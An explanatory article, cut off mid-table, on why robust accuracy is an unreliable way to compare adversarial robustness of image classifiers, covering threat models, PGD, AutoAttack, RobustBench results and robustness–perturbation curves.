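# Why robust accuracy is an unreliable metric for comparing adversarial robustness

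## What robust accuracy measures and how it is computed

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every alteration an attacker is allowed to make. Researchers use it mainly for image classifiers, which assign each image one label from a fixed list. Clean accuracy, the more familiar measure, is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly, and it can differ greatly from robust accuracy.

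About a decade ago, Szegedy and others found that neural networks misclassify images only slightly different from ones they classify correctly (reported in Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*). An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to cause an error. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, an adversarial example could be so close to the original that a person saw no difference.

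### Threat models, norms and budgets

No classifier can withstand an attacker who may do anything, since that attacker could swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog. Any statement about robustness therefore needs a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides this into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the whole model including its weights, to black-box access, where the attacker may only be able to submit images and see the model's answers.

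Most evaluations assume white-box access because it allows the strongest attacks. Carlini and colleagues also cite the cryptographic principle that a defender should not rely on keeping the design secret. A model that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold. Results from different threat models don't belong in one ranking. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act in the physical world, makes this point about attack success rates, the share of attack attempts that succeed.

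For images, the attacker's capabilities are usually defined by a limit on the size of the change. A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers, three per pixel (red, green and blue), which researchers commonly scale to between 0 and 1. Subtracting the original image from the altered one gives another list, the perturbation δ, and a norm measures the size of δ as a single number. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three widely used norms, ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞; ℓ1 is a less common fourth. The table gives all four norms for two alterations of an image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures, each with 32 × 32 pixels and therefore 3,072 numbers.

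| Norm | What it measures | Every number shifted by 8/255 | One black pixel turned white |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | how many pixels change | 1,024 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 96.4 | 3 |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 1.74 | 1.73 |
| ℓ∞ | largest change to any single number | 0.031 | 1 |

The two alterations are almost the same size under ℓ2, but the white pixel is about thirty times larger under ℓ∞ and a thousand times smaller under ℓ0. The choice of norm therefore determines which changes count as small. ℓ0 and ℓ1 favour sparse changes, while ℓ2 and ℓ∞ allow faint changes spread over the whole picture. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a model robust to spread-out changes may be substantially weaker against sparse ones.

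The perturbation budget ε is the largest perturbation size the attacker may use. A budget such as 8/255 is written as a fraction of 255 because image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which is then divided by 255 to fit the range from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change all the red, green and blue values at once, each by at most eight levels up or down. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues described in 2021, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet under ℓ∞, and 0.5 for CIFAR-10 under ℓ2. These values come from earlier work, where they were chosen so that the true label should stay the same anywhere within the budget.

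Real attackers do not measure their changes in norms, and Carlini and colleagues concede that this kind of threat model is highly limited. They defend it by arguing that a model that fails under such small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. Passing the test is much weaker evidence, because a model that passes may still fail under realistic changes.

### The exact quantity, and why nobody computes it for large models

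Write f(x) for the label that the model gives to image x, and let the test set hold N images x₁ to x_N with correct labels y₁ to y_N. Exact robust accuracy at budget ε is then

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

The bracket with the bold 1 equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 when it is false. Because the formula takes the minimum over δ, a single δ that causes a misclassification sets the image's score to 0. The altered image must also be valid, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, since δ = 0 is always allowed. It can only fall or stay level as ε grows, and plotting it against ε gives the robustness–perturbation curve.

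Robust accuracy is hard to compute exactly because it requires knowing whether the network classifies every allowed alteration of an image correctly. At 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, so one image has up to 17^3072 altered versions, a number with 3,780 digits. Some methods avoid checking each version separately by using the structure of the network. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero otherwise. Once the on-or-off state of every unit is fixed, the network is a linear function and the search becomes easy. But n units have 2^n combinations of states, and *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that in the worst case a solver has to go through all of them.

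Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given budget of an image is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed example quickly by running the model on it, but no polynomial-time method can find one whenever one exists, unless P = NP. Proving that none exists is coNP-complete, so on the usual assumptions of complexity theory, some robust images have no short proof of robustness.

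Approximating the distance to the nearest adversarial example is also hard in general. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an estimate of the ℓ1 distance within a factor of about ln n of the true value, where n is the number of neurons. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows that the worst-case difficulty does not depend on exactly tuned weights, because it remains after small random noise is added to every weight, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP. All of these theorems concern the worst case, so a particular trained network may still be easy to check, and some small ones are.

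For anything larger, evaluators run an attack: an algorithm that takes an image and searches for one altered version, within the budget, that the model gets wrong. The two possible outcomes carry very different weight. If the search succeeds, the matter is settled, and the image does not count towards robust accuracy. If it fails, the evaluator has learned only that this search, along the path it happened to take, came across no error. A harmful alteration may sit somewhere else among the 17^3072. For any attack A, then,

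$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)\;\le\;\mathrm{RA}_A(\varepsilon)$$

where the right-hand side is the share of images that the model still gets right after A has done its work. Published robust accuracies are nearly always this right-hand side, an upper bound. (Certified accuracy, which rests on proofs, bounds the true value from below.) Croce and colleagues note that a badly chosen step size or too few steps can make a model look more robust than it is. Hence a high figure may come from a strong defence or from a weak attack, and the figure alone does not tell a reader which.

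### Two attacks step by step

Most attacks on image classifiers rely on the gradient of the loss. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how far the output of a model with weights θ is from the correct label y when the model is given the image x. Developers train the model by adjusting θ to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps θ fixed and changes x to raise it.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 paper, does this in a single step:

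$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

The gradient holds one entry for each number in the image, and the entry's sign shows whether raising that number raises or lowers the loss. FGSM uses only these signs, moving every number by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were exactly linear around x, this would increase it by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, the most that any ℓ∞ attack of size ε could achieve. Such faint changes succeed because their thousands of tiny contributions all raise the loss, whereas the contributions of random noise mostly cancel out. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised one network's error rate to 89.4%.

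Real loss functions are curved, so the direction that looks best at the starting point may be a poor one farther away. Carlini and colleagues advise against using FGSM alone and point out that Goodfellow and colleagues never meant it as a strong test of a defence.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard choice. Its update rule is

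$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns any point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. Under an ℓ∞ budget the procedure runs as follows.

1. Pick a random starting point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every number by α in the direction that raises the loss.
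4. Clip any number that has drifted more than ε from its original value, or outside the range from 0 to 1.
5. Go back to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is used up, then, if time allows, begin again from a new random start.

For example, a colour value might start at 100, with a budget of 8 levels and steps of 2. If the random start moves it to 103 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the next three steps take it to 105, 107 and 109. The projection then reduces 109 to 108, the budget's upper limit, and the value stays there unless the gradient changes sign.

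A model's robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. Mądry and colleagues reported results for one CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At ε = 8/255, its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

A stronger attack than PGD might lower the measured robust accuracy further. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do significantly better, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) compared PGD with an exact solver on networks small enough for the solver to handle. For an MNIST network at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, PGD found adversarial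 examples for 4.11% of the test images (counting those the network misclassified anyway), and the exact share was 4.38%. For a network of the same design at a budget of 0.4, PGD found them for 39.22%, and the exact share was 48.98%. The second network's robust accuracy would therefore be 60.8% if measured with PGD, when the true value was 51.0%.

Most of the misses were on images whose nearest adversarial example lay close to the edge of the budget, where a search has little room for error. Pooling attacks narrows the gap. When Marro and Lombardi ran seven together on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, the pool overestimated the distance to the nearest adversarial example by only 2% to 5% on average. This result is encouraging, but it covers only small networks, where exact answers are available for comparison.

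Adversarial training, the best-known defence, also uses PGD. Developers repeatedly attack the training images during training and adjust the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions, so that the model learns from the worst inputs the attack can find. Goodfellow and colleagues' early version, which used FGSM, cut the error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%.

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

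Papers on attacks tend to report a success rate, while papers on defences report robust accuracy. Converting between the two is easy if the denominator is known. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) computes accuracy under attack over all test images. It also computes the success rate of targeted attacks over all test images, but computes the success rate of untargeted attacks only over images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

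Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly. Attack A makes the model misclassify 300 of those 900. Attack B makes it misclassify 200, including 100 of the same images.

| Attack | Images broken | Images still correct | Robust accuracy | Success rate over the 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 600 | 60% | 33.3% |
| B | 200 | 700 | 70% | 22.2% |
| A and B together | 400 | 500 | 50% | 44.4% |

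The success rate is computed only over images that the model classified correctly before the attack, so the 100 images it got wrong from the start lower robust accuracy but do not affect the success rate. Robust accuracy therefore equals clean accuracy × (1 − success rate), which for attack A is 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. A second model with 75% clean accuracy would also have 60% robust accuracy if A succeeded against it 20% of the time, even though A succeeds against the first model a third of the time.

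The bottom row follows from the definition. An image is robust only if no allowed alteration breaks it, so it drops out as soon as either attack succeeds. Together, the attacks break 300 + 200 − 100 = 400 images. Averaging the two robust accuracies would give 65%, and using only the stronger attack would give 60%. Both figures are too high given the model's known failures. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to take the worst result for each image, and AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks behind the RobustBench leaderboard, combines its results this way. The combined figure of 50% is still an upper bound, since a third attack might break images that A and B both missed.

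Any robust accuracy figure depends on three choices by the evaluator. The attack determines how many of the existing harmful alterations are found. The labels determine which answers count as correct, on both the original image and the altered one. The task is the set of images and the question the model has to answer about them.

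## The case for one number from a standard attack suite

By 2021 researchers had written more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and Croce and colleagues complained that it was often unclear which defences worked and which had only been tested against weak attacks. Their benchmark, RobustBench, doesn't let people who propose a defence choose the attack, labels or task. All models on a given leaderboard are tested on the same images and labels, with the same budget and attacks. The maintainers run the attacks themselves instead of copying figures from papers.

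A shared test makes results comparable across years. On RobustBench, a CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues trained scores 44.04%, and the best model, from a 2024 paper, scores 73.71%. Both models faced the same test, so an easier test cannot explain the gap, though both scores are upper bounds and the true gap may be larger or smaller. Earlier attempts at a shared test had struggled. According to Croce and colleagues, two competitions in 2017 and 2018 covered only defences that existed by their deadlines, and a site that relied on volunteers to attack published defences received too few attacks to stay current.

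Supporters also argue that a worst-case score matches the attacker's situation. An attacker needs only one alteration that works and can choose the best attack available, and the score counts an image as robust only if every attack in the suite fails on it. They add that disputes are easy to settle, because anyone who doubts a score can produce altered images within the budget, and others can run the model on them to see whether it fails. Each successful challenge lowers the score and brings it closer to the true value.

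Croce and colleagues chose not to measure certified accuracy because it is often far below the true robust accuracy, especially for models not trained with certification in mind.

### How AutoAttack searches

The argument depends on having an attack suite that works on many models without adjustment. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack for this purpose. They had noticed that even papers that tried to follow the published guidelines on evaluation could overstate robustness, and they blamed the need to tune attacks by hand for each new defence. AutoAttack has no settings for the evaluator to choose. It runs four attacks in order, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

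1. **APGD with cross-entropy** follows the gradient of the usual training loss towards any wrong label.
2. **Targeted APGD with the DLR loss** follows the gradient of a different loss towards one chosen wrong label at a time.
3. **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest alteration that turns the correct label into a chosen wrong one. The image counts as broken if that alteration fits within the budget.
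4. **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It tries random changes, looks at the model's output scores and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries per image.

APGD, short for Auto-PGD, is PGD with an automatic step size. The success of ordinary PGD depends heavily on its fixed step size α. Croce and Hein found that its loss usually levelled off after a few steps, so running it for longer helped little. APGD starts with a step of 2ε, wide enough to carry a colour value from one end of its allowed range to the other. In a run of 100 steps it reviews its progress at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, and it halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

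- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss;
- the step size stayed the same at the last review, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since.

After each halving of the step size, the search resumes from the best point it has found. The long early steps explore the whole allowed region, and the short later ones refine that best point. Each step also keeps part of the previous one (momentum), which steadies the search while the steps are large.

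Across 43 models, average robust accuracy was 54.00% under APGD with cross-entropy loss and 54.84% under the best-performing fixed-step version of PGD. Switching APGD to the DLR loss had a larger effect, lowering the average to 48.53%.

### Why the DLR loss ignores scale

A classifier gives every label i a score zᵢ, and its answer is the label with the highest score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities pᵢ that add up to 1. The cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where y is the correct label, and its gradient is

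$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

If the model is almost certain of the correct label, p_y is close to 1 and all the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term in the gradient is multiplied by a number close to 0. For example, suppose a model gives four labels scores of 5, 3, 1 and −1, and the first label is correct. Softmax gives that label a probability of about 0.87, which leaves a usable gradient. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change their order for any image, so the model gives the same answers and is exactly as robust. But p_y now differs from 1 by about 10⁻⁸⁷, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

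Gradient masking occurs when a model makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial perturbations exist. Croce and Hein found a simple case in a published CIFAR-10 defence, whose gradients were zero for almost every colour value. Dividing the model's logits by a constant was enough to make PGD work again.

Their remedy, the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, works on the scores directly (researchers call them logits):

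$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{z_r-z_y}{s_1-s_3}$$

Here r is the wrong label with the highest score, and s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on are all the scores from highest to lowest. In the example the loss is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and multiplying the scores by 100 gives −200/400, which is still −0.5. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the loss either, because the constant cancels in both subtractions. The loss is negative while the model is right and becomes positive once a wrong label has the highest score.

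AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which replaces the strongest rival r with a chosen wrong label t:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t=\frac{z_t-z_y}{s_1-\tfrac{1}{2}(s_3+s_4)}$$

The denominator has to change as well. With the old one, a target in third place would make the numerator the negative of the denominator, so the loss would be constant at −1 and its gradient would be zero. The attack tries the nine wrong labels with the highest scores on the original image, one at a time. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong labels, so the attack tries them all. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so the limit reduces computation, and FAB uses the same limit for the same reason. Outside MNIST, the targeted version beat the untargeted one on 35 of 36 models.

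### Why AutoAttack keeps the worst result for each image

The four attacks fail on different models, and even on one model they may break different images. The table shows Croce and Hein's results for five CIFAR-10 defences. The budget is 8/255, except for neural level sets and k-winners-take-all, which use the nearly identical 0.031. All figures are percentages, and those from "APGD, cross-entropy" to "All four" are robust accuracies.

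| Defence | Clean accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Neural level sets | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
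| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 | 58.6 |

On the model with PGD adversarial training, the three gradient-based attacks give robust accuracies within half a point of each other. On other models, a single attack could be badly misleading. Cross-entropy APGD barely lowers the accuracy of neural level sets, the defence with the vanishing gradients. FAB found no adversarial examples for the images that the k-winners-take-all model had classified correctly, while Square Attack, usually the weakest of the four, found them for most of those images. For bilateral adversarial training, robust accuracy under the combined attacks is almost two points lower than under the best single attack, because some images withstood FAB but not another attack.

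AutoAttack's results for two models can be checked against proven lower bounds on robust accuracy. In RobustBench, Croce and colleagues list a small CIFAR-10 network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, and AutoAttack left it at 32.64%. For an MNIST network with a proven minimum of 93.32%, Croce and Hein measured 93.96%. AutoAttack can therefore have missed harmful alterations for at most 0.40% of the images in the first case and 0.64% in the second. However, both networks were trained to be easy to certify, so these results may not hold for the large networks at the top of the leaderboard.

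### The 2020 re-evaluation

When Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, they ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of which had appeared at leading conferences. They could compare its result with the originally reported robust accuracy for 49 deterministic models, and AutoAttack's figure was lower for 48 of them. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. In the worst case, an MNIST model's robust accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero. AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher for the remaining model, whose developers had used an attack with 180 restarts that required far more computation.

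Some of the original papers had tested only a subset of the images, which could account for a small part of the differences but not for drops of 30 points. The drops also changed the ranking of the defences. Among the CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, adversarial interpolation training had the highest reported robust accuracy, at 68.7%. AutoAttack reduced this to 36.45%, well below the 44.04% of the older PGD-trained model. The model that ranked first under AutoAttack was trained with additional unlabelled images, and its accuracy fell only from 62.5% to 59.53%.

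Croce and Hein also tested defences that add randomness to the model, averaging 20 gradient computations at each step to cancel out the noise. All nine results were lower than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test that every new defence should have to pass, not as the strongest possible attack.

### RobustBench's entry conditions

A fixed suite is fair only to models that it can attack properly. Croce and colleagues therefore exclude three kinds of model from RobustBench.

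First, a model must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to its input. Some defences round the colour values before passing them to the network. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and APGD cannot make progress. An attacker can get around this by replacing the rounding with a smooth function when computing the gradient, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). But the attacker has to choose a suitable function for each defence, which is hard to standardise. Croce and colleagues knew of no competitive defence that relied on zero gradients alone.

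They also require a deterministic model, which always gives the same answer to the same image. If the answer varies from run to run, it is not obvious what it means for an image to be robust, and the definition of robust accuracy has to change. Randomness also makes the gradients noisy. Croce and Hein had judged AutoAttack suitable for randomised defences a year earlier, but Croce and colleagues were more cautious because averaging over many runs does not always produce a strong attack.

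The last condition rules out models that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image, for example to clean it up first. To get a gradient, the attacker would have to trace the effect of each pixel through every round of that optimisation, which takes a lot of computation or doesn't work. Attacks on such defences usually need hand-written loss functions.

New entries also need a public paper, and their developers must share the trained weights with the maintainers, though not necessarily with everyone. Croce and colleagues promise to relax the three technical conditions if someone finds a reliable standard test for the excluded models.

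### Lower figures from adaptive attacks

Meeting the conditions does not guarantee that AutoAttack's figure is accurate. The k-winners-take-all model met them, but Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowered its robust accuracy by more than 10 points after the gradient-based attacks had finished. That was suspicious, because gradient-based attacks should normally do better. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, and robust accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

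For such cases, RobustBench's maintainers welcome adaptive attacks, which are designed against one particular defence using knowledge of how it works. RobustBench shows each model's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the lowest accuracy from any evaluation, and ranks models by the lowest. One CIFAR-10 entry dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% after an evaluator crafted altered images on the model that the entry was built from and then tested the entry on them.

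### The leaderboards in 2025 and 2026

In April 2026, a very large convolutional network, a WideResNet-94-16, ranked first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard at 8/255, with a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Its developers had trained it with 300 million additional synthetic images. If AutoAttack alone decided the ranking, first place would have gone to the same network with MeanSparse, an added operation that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. That version scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, but an adaptive attack using APGD and BPDA reduced its robust accuracy to 73.10%.

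The same thing happened to two more MeanSparse entries, one of them on RobustBench's leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 labels.

| Original model | Dataset | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
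| WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seemed to improve each network by one to two points. Under the adaptive attack, each scored lower than it had without MeanSparse. The policy of accepting lower figures therefore prevented two incorrect first-place rankings, but only because somebody wrote the attack. In 83 of the 99 rows of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, AutoAttack's figure is also the lowest known. Stronger attacks may have failed on some of these models, and perhaps nobody has tried one on others.

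Croce and colleagues publish a table of ImageNet results at 4/255 with their software, in a version dated 11 April 2025 on PyPI. The top model comes from *MIMIR* (2023), a method that first trains a network to reconstruct partly hidden, attacked images. Its robust accuracy is 59.68%, and the runner-up's is 59.56%. The benchmark's example command for ImageNet uses 5,000 images, and with that many the lead would be six images. Croce and colleagues warn that even clean accuracy on ImageNet can shift slightly with the version of the supporting software, so the order of the top two models means little.

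The table also omits the highest published result. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reported 71.0% under AutoAttack for a billion-parameter model trained on a billion images.

### Limits that the benchmark's authors concede

Croce and colleagues accept that their entry conditions may bias the leaderboard, since they exclude even good defences that use randomness. They chose to test fewer defences reliably rather than admit more and risk grossly overstating the robustness of some.

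They also caution against reading the ranking of models as a ranking of methods. Extra training data clearly raises both clean and robust accuracy, and larger networks have an advantage too. Some developers wanted a compact network or quick training and accepted a lower score. Others aimed at robustness over a range of perturbation budgets, which a leaderboard with a single budget does not reward. RobustBench lists these differences beside the entries but doesn't adjust the scores for them.

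Their broadest concession is that resistance to small ℓp changes is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, and that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use. Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image corruption, but Croce and colleagues give an exception, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images covered in heavy artificial fog. An ordinary model at the bottom of the leaderboard, with a robust accuracy of zero, classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three adversarially trained models classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly.

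## The case for the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size

RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 models at a single ℓ∞ budget, 8/255. Critics argue that robustness depends on the budget, and that a model that leads at one budget can trail at another. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed plotting a model's robust error (100% minus its robust accuracy) against every budget from zero up. Carlini and colleagues recommended a similar plot the same year.

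Few researchers followed the advice. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) reviewed 22 papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results for only one perturbation budget, five for a few, and five for a wide range.

### Models that change places

Risse and colleagues tested five small CIFAR-10 networks with the same design but different training. The table gives their robust accuracy under PGD at three ℓ∞ budgets, all within the range that researchers commonly use. Margin regularisation is a training method that pushes a network's decision boundary, where its predicted label changes, away from the training images.

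| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Loss with a provable robustness bound | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ together | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first in accuracy at a perturbation size of 1/255, third at 4/255 and fourth at 8/255. However, these networks are weak. The adversarially trained one has 8% accuracy at the standard budget, while the model from Mądry and colleagues has 44% against the stronger AutoAttack.

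Dong and colleagues found a reversal between two better models, one trained with ordinary adversarial training and the other with a variant called TRADES. At a perturbation size of 8/255, TRADES led by 56.8% to 48.3% under an attack almost identical to PGD. It also led at 0.05 (about 13/255), but the model with ordinary adversarial training was ahead at 0.15 (about 38/255). This reversal may not matter much, since Carlini and colleagues note that most CIFAR-10 images become unrecognisable at 0.2.

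In theory, the ranking of two models by robust accuracy can reverse any number of times as the perturbation budget grows. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite sets of budgets that don't overlap, there is a data distribution and a pair of classifiers such that the first classifier has higher robust accuracy at every budget in one set and the second does at every budget in the other. Their proof places points on a line at suitable distances from two decision boundaries. It shows that a ranking based on any fixed list of budgets can reverse at other budgets, but not how often this happens with real models.

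Risse and colleagues also worry that developers may tune a model to the perturbation budget used to evaluate it. A training method could push the decision boundary just beyond that budget for most images and do little else. They found that the curves of two networks trained for a budget of 0.1, one on MNIST and one on a similar set of clothing pictures, change slope at about 0.1. They read this as a possible sign of such overfitting. Testing only at 0.1 would not have revealed the change in slope.

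### The curve and the smallest harmful alteration

Let d*(x) be the size of the smallest alteration that makes the model misclassify image x, with d*(x) = 0 if the model gets the unaltered image wrong. The image withstands a budget ε exactly when d*(x) is larger than ε. The robustness–perturbation curve is therefore

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[d^{*}(x_i)>\varepsilon\big]$$

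This is exact robust accuracy again, but now one number per image determines it at every budget.

Suppose the smallest harmful alterations for a test set's four images are 0, 4, 6 and 10 colour levels (each 1/255). Robust accuracy is 75% for budgets below 4 levels, 50% from 4 to 6, 25% from 6 to 10, and zero from 10 on. The area under this curve is 0.75 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 5 levels, which is also the average of 0, 4, 6 and 10. The area always equals the average because each of the N images adds 1/N to the curve's height from zero up to d*(x), the image's smallest harmful alteration.

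Carlini and colleagues suggest the mean or median distance as the most useful single number when an attack has no budget. The median is the budget at which the model misclassifies half the images. *RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark suite, treats the usual budgets as arbitrary and reports half-distortion, another single figure that needs no budget. But any single figure can hide a crossing between two models' curves. In the comparison by Dong and colleagues, the median distance was 0.037 for TRADES and 0.030 for ordinary adversarial training, which doesn't show that their ranking reverses at larger budgets.

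### How a minimum-norm attack estimates the curve

A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, whereas PGD searches within a fixed budget. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) divides minimum-norm attacks into three families. The first minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the model's confidence in the correct label, and needs a suitable weight for each image. The second, which includes FAB from AutoAttack, moves along the decision boundary towards the original image. The third takes projected gradient steps and adjusts the budget as it goes.

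Their own attack, Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN), belongs to the third family. It uses the margin L, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. L is negative when the model is wrong.

1. Start at the original image and compute L and its gradient.
2. Until the search has found an error, set ε to the size of the current alteration plus an estimate of the remaining distance to the boundary. Under ℓ∞, the estimate is L divided by the sum of the absolute gradient entries.
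3. Take a step that lowers L, then project the result back to within ε of the original and into the valid range of colours.
4. If the model is now wrong, save the alteration if it is the smallest so far, and reduce ε by a small fraction.
5. If the model is right again after an earlier success, increase ε by a small fraction.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, computing L and its gradient afresh each time and making ever smaller changes to ε, then return the smallest alteration saved.

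If the margin is 2 and the absolute gradient entries add up to 100, the first estimate is 2/100 = 0.02, or about five colour levels. It would be exact for a linear model with no limits on colour values. For a real network, it only brings the search close to the boundary. After that, ε moves above and below the best value found and gradually settles.

One run of a minimum-distance attack gives each image a distance, and robust accuracy at any budget is the share of images whose distance exceeds it. A fixed-budget attack needs several runs to find that distance. Dong and colleagues ran a binary search for each image to find the lowest budget at which the attack succeeded, and *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) uses the same procedure.

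The distances can be too large but never too small, so the measured curve lies on or above the true curve at every budget.

### The attack frontier and the Attack Optimality Index

Several attacks together give a better estimate of the curve than one. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for comparing single attacks, takes the smallest perturbation with which any attack in a pool succeeds on each image. The resulting curve is the lowest that the pool can produce, and Scionis and colleagues call it the attack frontier.

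The area under an attack's curve, abbreviated AUREC, summarises the attack over all budgets up to ε_min, where the frontier reaches zero:

$$\mathrm{AUREC}_a=\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\min}}\rho_a(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon$$

A stronger attack leaves a smaller area. But areas from different models aren't comparable, since some models have higher clean accuracy or withstand larger budgets. The Attack Optimality Index (AOI) corrects for both:

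$$\mathrm{AOI}_a=\frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}-\mathrm{AUREC}_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min}-\mathrm{AUREC}_{\text{frontier}}}$$

Here ρ(0) is clean accuracy, and ρ(0) × ε_min is the area that would remain if an attack never succeeded. The AOI is thus the share of the area removed by the whole pool that one attack removes alone. Suppose two attacks on the four images find these distances, in colour levels:

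| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
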